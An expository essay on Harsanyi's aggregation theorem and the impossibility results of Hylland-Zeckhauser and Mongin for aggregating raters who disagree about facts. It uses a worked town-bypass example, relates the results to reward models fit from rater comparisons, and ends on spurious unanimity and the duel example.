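# Harsanyi's theorem and the Mongin impossibility when raters disagree about facts

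## Harsanyi's theorem and its assumption of shared probabilities

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the field that studies how to turn several people's preferences into one ranking. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) considered a group whose members all rank risky options by expected utility, and whose collective ranking has the same form. He proved that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Philosophers know the theorem mainly as an argument for utilitarianism. It also bears on the practical problem of combining judgements from people who disagree, where it is easy to miss that the theorem requires everyone to accept the same probabilities. Aanund Hylland, Richard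 Zeckhauser, Philippe Mongin and others later proved that without this condition the result fails except in special cases.

Companies that train AI systems face this problem because much of their training data comes from raters, people who judge or compare AI responses. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. The developer shows a rater two responses to the same prompt and asks which she prefers. The developer then uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a neural network, that gives each response a score. The network is adjusted until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A training algorithm then changes the AI system so that its responses earn higher scores. This method assumes that a single true reward function determines all the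 raters' choices, apart from noise. Conitzer and colleagues observe that if raters really do differ, fitting the model already aggregates their preferences, in a rather opaque way. A comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons. She may have picked a response because she thinks its claims are true, or because she likes what would happen if people followed it.

### Acts, beliefs and utilities

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether her town should build a bypass. Response X urges the town to build it, and response Y is neutral. Nobody is sure whether a bypass would bring in trade and make the town busier, or carry the traffic away and leave it quieter. Two raters compare the responses, each considering what would happen if the town took the advice.

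Decision theorists have a fixed vocabulary for such a case:

- A *state* is one way the unknown facts might be. In state T a bypass would make the town busier; in state F it would make the town quieter.
- An *outcome* is what finally happens, such as a quieter town with a bypass.
- An *act* is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. X is the act "busier if T, quieter if F", and Y is the act "no change either way".
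- A *belief* is a person's probabilities for the states, say 60% for T and 40% for F.
- A *lottery* is an option whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. If both raters put T at 60%, then X is a lottery for them.
- A *utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Rater 1 wants a livelier town and values busier at +1 and quieter at −2. Rater 2 wants peace, so he values busier at −2 and quieter at +1. Both value Y at 0.

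A rater's choices between gambles determine her utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, and it works equally well with roads. We can set "no change" at 0 and "busier" at 1 on rater 1's scale, and then ask how probable the busier town must be for her to be indifferent between building and not building. If she says two in three, her utility for the quieter town must be −2, because 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but once we choose them, her preferences determine the remaining utility.

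Under *subjective expected utility*, a person ranks acts by their average utility, weighting each outcome by the probability she gives it. If rater 1 gives T probability p, then X is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2 to her. At p = 60%, X is worth −0.2, so she prefers Y.

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities come with the problem (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where they do not (as in a horse race) (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built expected utility theory in the 1940s for risk, and in their version the probabilities are part of the description of each option. Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in 1954. He proved that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if she had a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities, and that her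 preferences determine those probabilities uniquely. Two people with different preferences among acts therefore typically have different probabilities. Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

### The theorem and its weights

The other ingredient is the Pareto condition, the requirement that the group adopt any preference all its members share. It comes in several strengths:

- *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If neither rater cares which of two wordings of Y the town reads, the group ranks the wordings level.
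- *Pareto weak preference*: if every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. If rater 1 likes a version of Y with a map and rater 2 does not care, the group may not rank the map version lower.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every member strictly prefers one option, so does the group. If both raters prefer Y to X, the group does too.
- *Strong Pareto*: this is Pareto indifference plus the demand that the group strictly prefer any option that at least one member strictly prefers and no member opposes. Here the group must rank the map version higher.

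Harsanyi's original theorem needs only the indifference version. Write Uᵢ for member i's expected utility from a lottery and U₀ for the group's. If all n members and the group maximise expected utility over the same lotteries, and the group is indifferent whenever all the members are, then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The constant b only shifts the zero of the group's scale, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The weights a₁ to aₙ determine how the raters' utilities combine, and under Pareto indifference alone they can have any sign. For example, a group that reversed rater 1's ranking, with U₀ = −U₁, would still be indifferent whenever all the raters were.

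The stronger versions rule this out. Mongin states in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative under Pareto weak preference, and all positive under strong Pareto. Weak Pareto also yields non-negative weights, provided that every member strictly ranks at least one pair of options the same way. (Without such a pair, weak Pareto would never apply.) The bypass case contains such a pair, because if T and F are equally likely, X is worth −0.5 to each rater and both strictly prefer Y. The weights need not be unique. For example, if two members have identical utilities, only the total of their two weights matters.

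### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses the list of the members' expected utilities from each lottery. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list must have the same value for the group, so U₀ depends only on the list. Now suppose two lotteries are mixed, with the first played with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ. Because expected utilities are averages, each member's utility for the mixture is the λ-weighted average of her utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true for the group. The function from lists to group utilities therefore preserves weighted averages, so it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

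In the bypass case the lists are (0, 0) for no change, (1, −2) for a busier town and (−2, 1) for a quieter one. The group's values for these three outcomes determine the weights. If the group values no change at 0 and each of the other two outcomes at −1, then a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more intuitive proof, which also shows what the Pareto condition commits a group to. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. One coin toss gives both of them their favourite or both of them a coconut. Another gives one of them their favourite and the other a coconut, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has the same even chance in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The group therefore cannot care whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or only one of them is, and a few lines of algebra then show that the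 group's utility is a sum of individual utilities. Someone who values equality for its own sake may well care, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for risky prospects. The fruit proof also requires that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi assumed without saying so. The averaging proof above does not need this assumption, so it still applies to the bypass example, where the town cannot become both busier and quieter.

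The weights depend on the scale used for each rater's utilities. If all of rater 1's utilities are multiplied by ten and her weight is divided by ten, the group's ranking stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore means something only after somebody has decided that one unit on her scale matches one unit on rater 2's, and the theorem doesn't determine that comparison. In Harsanyi's version, the weights are also specific to one set of utility functions. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) proves a version in which the same weights apply whatever utilities the raters have, on the further condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on the raters' utilities for those two.

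Amartya Sen began a long dispute over whether utilities derived from choices between gambles measure well-being at all or only reflect a person's attitude to risk. The dispute matters if the theorem is to establish utilitarianism, but the weighted-sum formula holds either way.

### Where the shared probabilities enter

The mixing step in the proof used the same number λ for everyone. That is harmless for lotteries, since everyone accepts a lottery's probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that Harsanyi's framework therefore lets people differ in their values but not in their beliefs. They find this rather restrictive, because much real disagreement is about how to reach goals that nearly everyone shares.

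The algebra is easy to see with two raters. Write u₁ and u₂ for their utilities from X in each state, and suppose that both give T the probability p. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is

a₁[p·u₁(T) + (1 − p)·u₁(F)] + a₂[p·u₂(T) + (1 − p)·u₂(F)],

and it rearranges to

p·[a₁u₁(T) + a₂u₂(T)] + (1 − p)·[a₁u₁(F) + a₂u₂(F)].

The second line is an expected utility with probability p, where the utility of each outcome is the weighted sum of the raters' utilities. So the group behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who holds the raters' common belief. Mongin and Pivato derive Harsanyi's theorem this way within Savage's framework, as the case in which the probabilities factor out. If the raters held different values of p, there would be no common probability to factor out.

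With the bypass numbers, X is worth 3p − 2 to rater 1 and 1 − 3p to rater 2. Rater 1 prefers X only if p is above two thirds, and rater 2 prefers it only if p is below one third. No value of p satisfies both, so at least one rater always opposes X, and both oppose it when p is between one third and two thirds. The two expected utilities always add up to −1, so a group with equal weights ranks X below Y at every p. A traffic study that moved both raters to a new shared probability could change who opposes X, but at least one of them would still oppose it.

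When one rater favours X and the other opposes it, the group's preference depends on their weights. At p = 0.9, X is worth 0.7 to rater 1 and −1.7 to rater 2, so the group favours X if rater 1's weight is more than about 2.4 times rater 2's. When both raters oppose X, the group opposes it whatever positive weights they have.

### Ex ante and ex post

We can judge a response *ex ante*, by each person's own expectations before anyone knows the facts, or *ex post*, by the outcomes once the facts are known. The following figures are the utilities of X, and Y's utility is 0 throughout.

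| | State T (busier) | State F (quieter) | Expected, if both give T probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | −2 | 3p − 2 |
| Rater 2 | −2 | +1 | 1 − 3p |
| Equal-weight sum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When p = 1/2, both raters expect −0.5 from X ex ante, and they agree that the town is better off with Y. Ex post, if the town builds and becomes busier, rater 1 is glad and rater 2 is sorry, and the reverse is true if it becomes quieter. Raters can therefore agree before the facts are known even though they would disagree in every state.

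The group's verdict is nevertheless −1 whether it is calculated ex ante or ex post. The ex ante calculation works along the rows first to find each rater's expected utility, then adds down the last column. The ex post calculation adds down each state's column first, then averages those totals with the probability p. In Mongin and Pivato's more general definitions, the ex ante approach applies the Pareto condition to people's preferences over uncertain prospects. The ex post approach applies it to their preferences over final outcomes and adds a rule, such as expected utility, for how the group should handle uncertainty. A group can follow both approaches under risk. Once raters 1 and 2 have different probabilities for T, there is no single p for the last column, and the two calculations can give different answers.

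## The impossibility results for people with different beliefs

The two raters have the same utilities as before but now disagree about traffic. Rater 1, who wants a livelier town, puts the probability of T (a bypass would make the town busier) at 0.8. Rater 2, who wants peace, puts it at 0.2. Each therefore thinks the bypass would probably bring the town they want. Response X has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 for rater 1 and 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 for rater 2. Y still has an expected utility of 0. Both raters prefer X, so by weak Pareto the group must prefer it too.

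But their utilities still add up to −1 in either state, so a group that adds them with equal weights ranks X below Y, as before. Both raters support X only because they disagree about the facts, since no shared belief would lead them both to support it.

We can see where the reversal comes from by working out what X would be worth to each rater under the other's beliefs:

| Expected utility of X | With rater 1's beliefs (T at 0.8) | With rater 2's beliefs (T at 0.2) |
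|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's utilities | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Rater 2's utilities | −1.4 | 0.4 |

The raters' actual preferences depend only on the two entries of 0.4. A group that averages the beliefs to 0.5 and adds the utilities uses all four entries, each with weight one half, and gets ½ × (0.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 + 0.4) = −1. The two entries of −1.4 combine one rater's beliefs with the other's utilities, so they describe people who don't exist, such as someone who loves peace and is fairly sure that a bypass would bring crowds.

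Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, noticed this kind of reversal in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, where a panel of experts advises a decision maker who has no opinion of his own. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, gives a modified version with two people, Alice and Bob, and two options, x and y. Alice gives the two states probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and Bob gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Alice's utilities in those states are 10 and 3 for x, and 1 and 6 for y. Bob's are 2 and 9 for x, and 9 and 2 for y. Alice's expected utility is 4.4 for x and 5.0 for y, and Bob's is 4.1 for x and 6.9 for y, so both prefer y. If we average their probabilities and their utilities, x has an expected utility of 6 and y only 4.45.

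Averaging the probabilities differently would not help. Alice and Bob's average utility for x is 6 in both states, while for y it is 5 in one state and 4 in the other, so x has the higher expected utility at any probability. Whether a group should honour this kind of agreement is a separate question, and Gilboa and colleagues argue that it need not.

Unequal weights can bring the group into agreement with both raters on a single pair of options. Suppose the group gives rater 2 a fifth of rater 1's weight and adopts rater 1's belief that T has probability 0.8. Then X is worth 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.4) = 0.12 to the group, so the group prefers X, as both raters do. The bypass case alone therefore does not prove an impossibility. The theorems below require the group to respect unanimous preferences over every pair of acts, and this group fails to do so on other pairs.

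### A proof for two raters

The proof needs more acts than X and Y. One convenient source is the framework Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, in which an act may yield a lottery in each state. People can disagree about the state, but they all accept the odds of any lottery that follows. The outcomes can also occur in any combination. For instance, the town could get busier in state F if it opened a market instead of building a road.

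Two lotteries do most of the work:

- *Mostly busier*: the town becomes busier with probability 2/3 and quieter with probability 1/3. Rater 1's utility is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, the same as for no change. Rater 2's is 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 1 = −1.
- *Mostly quieter*: the town becomes busier with probability 1/3 and quieter with probability 2/3. By the same arithmetic, this is worth −1 to rater 1 and 0 to rater 2.

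Each lottery hurts one rater and leaves the other as well off as before, so we can use it to learn how the group treats the rater it hurts.

The first of two acts gives "mostly busier" if T is true and no change if F is true. The second gives no change if T is true and a one-in-four chance of "mostly busier" if F is true. Rater 1 is indifferent between them because every outcome here is worth 0 to her. Rater 2 is also indifferent, because he expects 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 from the first act and 0.8 × (−1/4) = −0.2 from the second. By Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent too. If the group gives rater 2's loss any weight, it can be indifferent only if it thinks F is four times as likely as T, which is what rater 2 believes.

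The same test also applies to "mostly quieter". Rater 1 expects the same loss from a one-in-four chance of this lottery in state T as from the whole lottery in state F, and rater 2 is indifferent between the two. If the group gives rater 1's loss any weight, it must think T is four times as likely as F. The group can't hold both this belief and the one from the previous test, so it must give one of the raters no weight.

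The general argument uses the same steps, written in algebra. Here pᵢ(s) is person i's probability of state s, uᵢ(R) is her utility from a lottery R, and p₀ and u₀ are the group's probability and utility. Setting everyone's utility for no change at 0 removes the constants.

Harsanyi's theorem still applies to acts, because all the raters accept the odds of a coin that mixes two acts, whatever they believe about the states. Pareto indifference therefore gives, for every act,

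U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂.

Apply this to an act that yields R in state s and no change in every other state. Each person's expected utility from it is her probability of s times her utility from R, so

p₀(s)u₀(R) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(R) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(R).

Next apply it to an act that yields R in every state. Beliefs drop out, which leaves

u₀(R) = a₁u₁(R) + a₂u₂(R).

Substituting this formula for u₀ into the previous line and collecting terms gives

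a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(R) + a₂[p₀(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(R) = 0.

This has to hold for every lottery R. If R is "mostly quieter", which is worth −1 to rater 1 and 0 to rater 2, only the a₁ term remains, so either a₁ is zero or the group shares rater 1's probability of s. If R is "mostly busier", the same reasoning shows that either a₂ is zero or the group shares rater 2's probability. If both weights are nonzero, then p₁ = p₀ = p₂ in every state, which means the raters agree about the facts. So if they disagree, one weight must be zero. The other cannot also be zero, because the group would then be indifferent between all acts, which the theorem assumes it is not.

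Suppose rater 2's weight is zero. The group then has rater 1's beliefs, and it ranks outcomes as she does if a₁ is positive and in reverse if a₁ is negative. Pareto indifference alone permits a negative a₁. Mongin calls a person an *overall dictator* if the group copies her beliefs and utilities, and an *inverse overall dictator* if it copies her beliefs but reverses her utilities. Pareto weak preference and weak Pareto rule out the reversal, which leaves only overall dictatorship.

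Even dictatorship fails under strong Pareto. If rater 1 dictates, the group is indifferent between no change and "mostly busier" because she is. Rater 2 strictly prefers no change and nobody opposes him, so strong Pareto requires the group to prefer no change. No expected-utility ranking meets all the conditions in this version.

Even when the raters disagree about facts, a group that ranks acts by Harsanyi's weighted sum, U₁ + U₂, respects every unanimous preference, including the one for X. But its ranking no longer has the form of an expected utility with one belief and one set of values. In state T the group weights rater 1's utilities by 0.8 and rater 2's by 0.2, so a busier town contributes 0.4 and a quieter one −1.4. In state F the weights swap, and so do the contributions. The group would therefore want a busy town if bypasses attract traffic and a quiet one if they divert it, even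 though neither rater's taste in towns depends on that. Utilities that vary with the state can represent such a ranking, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that compromise between two people is still very restricted so long as those utilities are identifiable.

### Three forms of the theorem

The published theorems differ in what they take as given. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual beliefs and utilities into a belief and a utility function for the group. They required that:

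- the group's belief depend only on the members' beliefs;
- the group's values depend only on the members' values;
- the group adopt any belief that all members share;
- the group's decisions always be Pareto optimal, so that no alternative is better for everyone by their own expectations.

They proved that only dictatorial rules for beliefs meet these requirements. Whatever the others think, the group copies one particular person's probabilities.

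For two raters, the proof above nearly gives this theorem. With the utilities fixed as in the bypass case, the rule must choose the group's values from those utilities alone. It must choose one rater's values, since any blend fails when beliefs differ. Suppose it chooses rater 1's. Her values then stay in place however the beliefs change, so the group's belief must be hers for every pair of different beliefs. When the beliefs coincide, the group adopts the shared belief, which is also hers. Rater 1 therefore fixes the group's belief in all cases. The separation of beliefs from values matters here because it prevents the rule from switching dictators when opinions about traffic change.

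One could still object that a town with two raters doesn't need a rule that covers every conceivable pair of people, and that it may see no harm in letting the group's belief depend on what the members want. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the best-known result in social choice theory, is open to a similar objection because it also concerns a rule for all possible sets of preferences. Arrow's rule also uses only rankings, and Harsanyi could do better by using utilities on a numerical scale. Numerical utilities don't remove the difficulty with beliefs, though, because the two-rater proof already allowed the group to use any weights it liked.

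The later theorems avoid the objection because they concern one *profile*, a fixed set of people with particular beliefs and utilities. Mongin credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish with a two-person result of this kind in 1989. In that result, the only compromises that maximise expected utility and respect what the two people agree on are their own individual rankings. This holds even if the group's belief may depend on anything at all, including the members' values. For a theorem about two people, this is hard to evade, because the impossibility can't be attributed to a rule or an unusual profile.

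Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the fixed-profile approach to any number of people. He worked in Savage's framework, which has no built-in lotteries, and got the effect of lotteries by dividing events into ever smaller ones. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, which first appeared in 1998, contains simpler proofs in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. In that paper, Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit probabilities, so he can only ask the experts which versions they prefer and form his own ranking from their answers. If he wants to be as coherent as they are and never to contradict them when they all agree, he ends up copying one expert.

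"Dictator" has a weaker meaning in these fixed-profile results than in Hylland and Zeckhauser's. It means only that the group's ranking matches one person's in one profile. Mongin's theorem allows the insurer to follow one expert on fire policies and another on floods, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser's kind of rule would require it to follow the same expert's probabilities every time. The fixed-profile theorems assume less, so they don't show who would prevail in other circumstances.

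### Mongin's conditions for larger groups

With two raters, the impossibility holds if their beliefs differ and their utilities are neither essentially the same nor exactly opposed. For larger groups, it requires stronger conditions, and Mongin gives one for beliefs and one for utilities.

Raters have *independent beliefs* (linear independence) when no rater's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', where weights may be negative. This requires at least as many states as raters. The bypass case has only two states, so three raters cannot have independent beliefs. For example, if two raters give T probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, a third rater's probability of 0.6 is two-thirds of 0.7 plus one-third of 0.4.

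*Independent values* (affine independence) means that no rater's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. Mongin shows that this holds exactly when, for each rater, there is a pair of lotteries between which she has a strict preference and everyone else is indifferent. One such pair for rater 1 is "mostly quieter" and no change, and one for rater 2 is "mostly busier" and no change. The condition requires more outcomes than raters.

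Raters whose values are independent always agree about something, a side effect of the condition on values that Mongin finds curious. An even chance of "mostly busier" or "mostly quieter" is worth −0.5 to each bypass rater, so both prefer no change. With any number of raters, everyone prefers a mixture of the options each rater likes more in her special pair to the same mixture of the options each likes less. Weak Pareto therefore always applies to at least one pair of options.

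Mongin's results for any number of raters depend on which condition holds and on the version of the Pareto condition:

| Pareto version | Beliefs independent | Values independent | Both independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | The group copies or reverses one rater's utilities | The group copies one rater's beliefs | One rater is an overall or inverse overall dictator |
| Pareto weak preference, or weak Pareto | The group copies one rater's utilities | The group copies one rater's beliefs | One rater is an overall dictator |
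| Strong Pareto | Impossible, unless all raters' utilities are essentially the same or exactly opposed | Impossible, unless all raters have the same beliefs | Impossible |

The entries for a single condition leave the group a little more freedom than the word "dictator" suggests. For larger groups with independent values, the last step of the proof gives aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] = 0 for every rater i and state s. Raters whose beliefs differ from the group's therefore get no weight, but all those who share its beliefs may count. Suppose ten raters have independent values, and six put the probability of T at 0.7 while four put it at 0.3. The group may adopt 0.7 and add up the values of the six, or adopt 0.3 and add up the values of the four, but it cannot give weight to raters from both sets. When beliefs are independent instead, only raters with essentially the same (or, under Pareto indifference,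 opposite) utilities can count together, and the group's belief is a weighted combination of theirs.

In both cases the group has to give zero weight to everyone on one side of some dividing line. That weight applies to the whole ranking, so the excluded raters can't influence even decisions unrelated to the disagreement. Suppose the six prevail in the group of ten. If the town later chooses between two street lotteries with agreed odds, the four raters who were more doubtful about traffic still have no say.

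Mongin concedes that the two independence conditions are more technical and harder to interpret than the simple differences that suffice for two people. The conditions express diversity in a convenient algebraic form, but a group can be diverse in the everyday sense without satisfying either.

### Where the problem disappears

If all raters have the same beliefs and the group adopts them, the bracketed differences in the proof are zero, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's original theorem.

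Identical values also remove the problem. Suppose that both raters want a livelier town and have rater 1's utilities, but put T at 0.8 and 0.2. The proof then requires only that

p₀ = (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)/(a₁ + a₂),

so the group's belief is a weighted average of the raters' beliefs. With equal weights it is 0.5. The raters expect 0.4 and −1.4 from X, and the group, with their common utilities and a belief of 0.5, expects −0.5, which is exactly the average. Any positive weights satisfy strong Pareto.

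The impossibility has a stranger exception when two raters' values are exactly opposed. Suppose rater 1 values a busier town at +1 and a quieter one at −1, rater 2 has the reverse values, and rater 1 gets nine times rater 2's weight. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is then an expected utility with rater 1's values and a probability of (9 × 0.8 − 0.2)/8 = 0.875 for T, which makes the group more confident than either rater. Rater 2's opinion moves the group's probability away from his own because his values are the opposite of the group's.

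These exceptions are knife-edge cases. If the raters' values differ as they do in the bypass case, a disagreement between 0.51 and 0.50 rules out compromise just as completely as one between 0.8 and 0.2. But when the raters nearly agree about the facts, most of the conflicts that would matter in practice disappear. Suppose a group puts T at 0.505 and adds the raters' utilities with equal weights. Its probability is 0.005 away from each rater's, and no act's utility to a rater differs by more than three units between the two states. So if both raters prefer some act to no change, the group can contradict them only when their expected gains add up to 0.03 or less.

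Larger groups can also avoid the impossibility, because both independence conditions can fail at once. The 1993 working-paper version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* describes the group's task as overdetermined, because the group's utility must be a combination of the members' utilities and its probability must also be a combination of their probabilities. Overdetermined equations can still have a solution if some of them repeat others. Mongin gives an example in that paper, and a simple one can be built with the bypass.

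Add a third rater whose utilities are the sum of the other two, u₃ = u₁ + u₂. She values a busier town at 1 − 2 = −1 and a quieter town at −2 + 1 = −1, so she wants the town left as it is. Let raters 1 and 2 put T at 0.6 and rater 3 put it at 0.4, and give all three equal weights. In state T the weighted sum of their utilities is

0.6u₁ + 0.6u₂ + 0.4(u₁ + u₂) = u₁ + u₂,

and in state F it is

0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.6(u₁ + u₂) = u₁ + u₂.

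The two lines match, so this is an expected utility with p₀ = 0.5 and u₀ = 2(u₁ + u₂). All the weights are positive, so the group satisfies strong Pareto. No rater's belief is 0.5, so there is no overall dictator. Rater 3 counts as a utility dictator by Mongin's definition, since the group's utilities are twice hers, but this is a coincidence of the equal weights. If the weights are 2, 1 and 1 and the beliefs are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, the group has p₀ = 0.6 and u₀ = 3u₁ + 2u₂, which match no rater's beliefs or values.

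These solutions exist because rater 3 shares a component of her values with each of the others. Her weight supports both u₁ and u₂, so the group's belief has to satisfy two equations together:

p₀ = (a₁p₁ + a₃p₃)/(a₁ + a₃) and p₀ = (a₂p₂ + a₃p₃)/(a₂ + a₃).

The group's probability p₀ must be a weighted average of rater 1's and rater 3's beliefs, and also of rater 2's and rater 3's. With equal weights, both averages are 0.5, halfway between 0.6 and 0.4. If rater 1 reads a traffic study and moves to 0.7, her average with rater 3 rises to 0.55 while the other stays at 0.5, so no p₀ can equal both. The group can make the averages match again by halving rater 1's weight, which gives p₀ = 0.5, or by tripling rater 2's, which gives p₀ = 0.55. Either way, a change in one rater's opinion about traffic changes how much somebody's wishes for the town count, which is hard to defend as a way of weighing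 people's interests.

For some beliefs, adding a third rater only adds another possible dictator. Suppose that raters 1 and 2 again have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, and that rater 3 has a belief of 0.5 and values that combine theirs. If all three have nonzero weight, p₀ must lie between 0.5 and 0.8 and also between 0.2 and 0.5. Only 0.5 meets both conditions, and it requires raters 1 and 2 to have zero weight, which makes rater 3 the dictator. If rater 3 has zero weight, the two-rater theorem applies to the other two, so one of them is the dictator.

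More states make a fit less likely. Introduce a state N, in which a bypass would make no difference to traffic, and let the raters' probabilities for T, F and N be as follows:

| | T | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rater 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both equations must now hold for N as well. Raters 2 and 3 both give N a probability of 0.2, so the group must too, but averaging rater 1's 0.1 with their 0.2 gives 0.2 only if rater 1 has no weight. The equation for T then requires that either rater 2 or rater 3 also have no weight. The three raters' beliefs are now independent, and with three different sets of values, the group again has an overall dictator.

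Hylland and Zeckhauser require beliefs to be combined separately from values, which rules out even the cases where a compromise belief would work. Under this requirement, a rule must return the same group belief for individual beliefs of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the three raters want. A group belief of 0.5 works when rater 3 wants the town left alone and the weights are equal. If there were more outcomes and the raters' values were independent, only 0.6 or 0.4 would work.

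## The case for discounting agreement that rests on opposed beliefs

The impossibility theorems show a conflict between requiring the group to rank acts by expected utility and requiring it to adopt every preference its members all share (the Pareto condition). One response is to relax the Pareto condition for agreements like the one on X, which the two raters favour because they expect opposite results from it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) calls it *spurious unanimity* when people share a preference but hold it for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, an obituary (Fleurbaey 2020), gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

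### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced the field for years before a journal published it online in 2015 and in print in 2016. He thinks the Pareto condition draws its appeal from two other principles that resemble it. The first is the democratic principle that what citizens unanimously decide should be carried out. But citizens can vote unanimously for a candidate even when some of them prefer someone else, because they are voting tactically. The second is that a group should choose an option if it makes everyone better off. But a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though he would be better off stopping. Without these two principles, the Pareto condition rests only on preferences, and a preference may express no more than a taste. Mongin points out that a taste for books is not by itself an argument for spending more on libraries.

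He then argues from three claims:

- The group needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
- Its members' preferences are not themselves such reasons.
- The group may consider only its members' preferences and their reasons for them.

Together these claims mean that the group can get its reasons only from its members' reasons. When those conflict, the group would need a further principle to decide between them, which the third claim also excludes. So the group has no reason to adopt either the shared preference or its opposite. It may still favour X, but only by accepting one rater's reasons, and then the other rater's agreement adds no further support.

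Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a neighbour that is modernising fast. An international organisation will build it as soon as the people of the poor country agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods, people and techniques, and they hope this will end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund it.

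Nobody in the story is irrational, and each side can defend its preference. The argument also doesn't require the group to maximise expected utility. The more usual case against the Pareto condition does, because it combines the impossibility theorem with the premise that the group must be as coherent as its members. Someone who argues this way must first show that a group should obey the same axioms as a person. Mongin needs only the weaker claim that a group should have reasons. He concedes that his argument is less sharp than a theorem, and a reader who thinks people are entitled to have their shared preferences honoured, whatever the reasons for them, will reject its second claim.

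### How easily opposed beliefs produce agreement

Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people have infinitely many spurious agreements whenever they have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Spurious agreement is therefore not limited to examples like the bypass and the bridge, which might look contrived.

In the easiest case, rater 1 thinks an event E is more likely than not, and rater 2 thinks it is less likely than not. Act *a* makes the town busier if E happens and quieter if it doesn't, and act *b* does the reverse. Rater 1 prefers *a* because she wants a busier town and expects E to happen. Rater 2 also prefers *a*, because he wants a quieter town and expects E not to happen.

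Milder disagreements have the same effect. Suppose rater 1 gives T a probability of 0.9 and rater 2 gives it 0.8, so both expect a bypass to make the town busier. In Savage's framework we can divide events as finely as we like, so we can choose an event E within T that both raters consider 60% as likely as T. For instance, E could be the event that T is true and a fair ten-sided die lands on six or less. Rater 1 gives E a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and rater 2 gives it 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which puts them on opposite sides of one half. With their usual utilities, *a* is worth −0.38 to rater 1 and *b* is worth −0.62, while to rater 2 they are worth −0.44 and −0.56. Both prefer *a*. If both had thought T unlikely, we could have divided F instead.

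According to Mongin, the impossibility theorem's technical conditions roughly guarantee that the Pareto condition will apply to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, and the proof needs both. He therefore considers weakening the Pareto condition so that the group must follow a shared preference only when the members agree both on which events are more probable and on which outcomes are better. The proof then fails, and rules without a dictator become possible. He later rejects this change because even agreement about probabilities can mislead when members have different private information.

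### The duel and the restricted Pareto condition

Gilboa and colleagues found a restriction that leads to a positive theorem. They motivate it with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, though either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so they cannot both be right. If they shared a belief, their expected utilities from the duel would add up to −4, and at least one of them would back out. The ordinary Pareto condition nevertheless requires society to prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, but they don't claim that society should forbid it.

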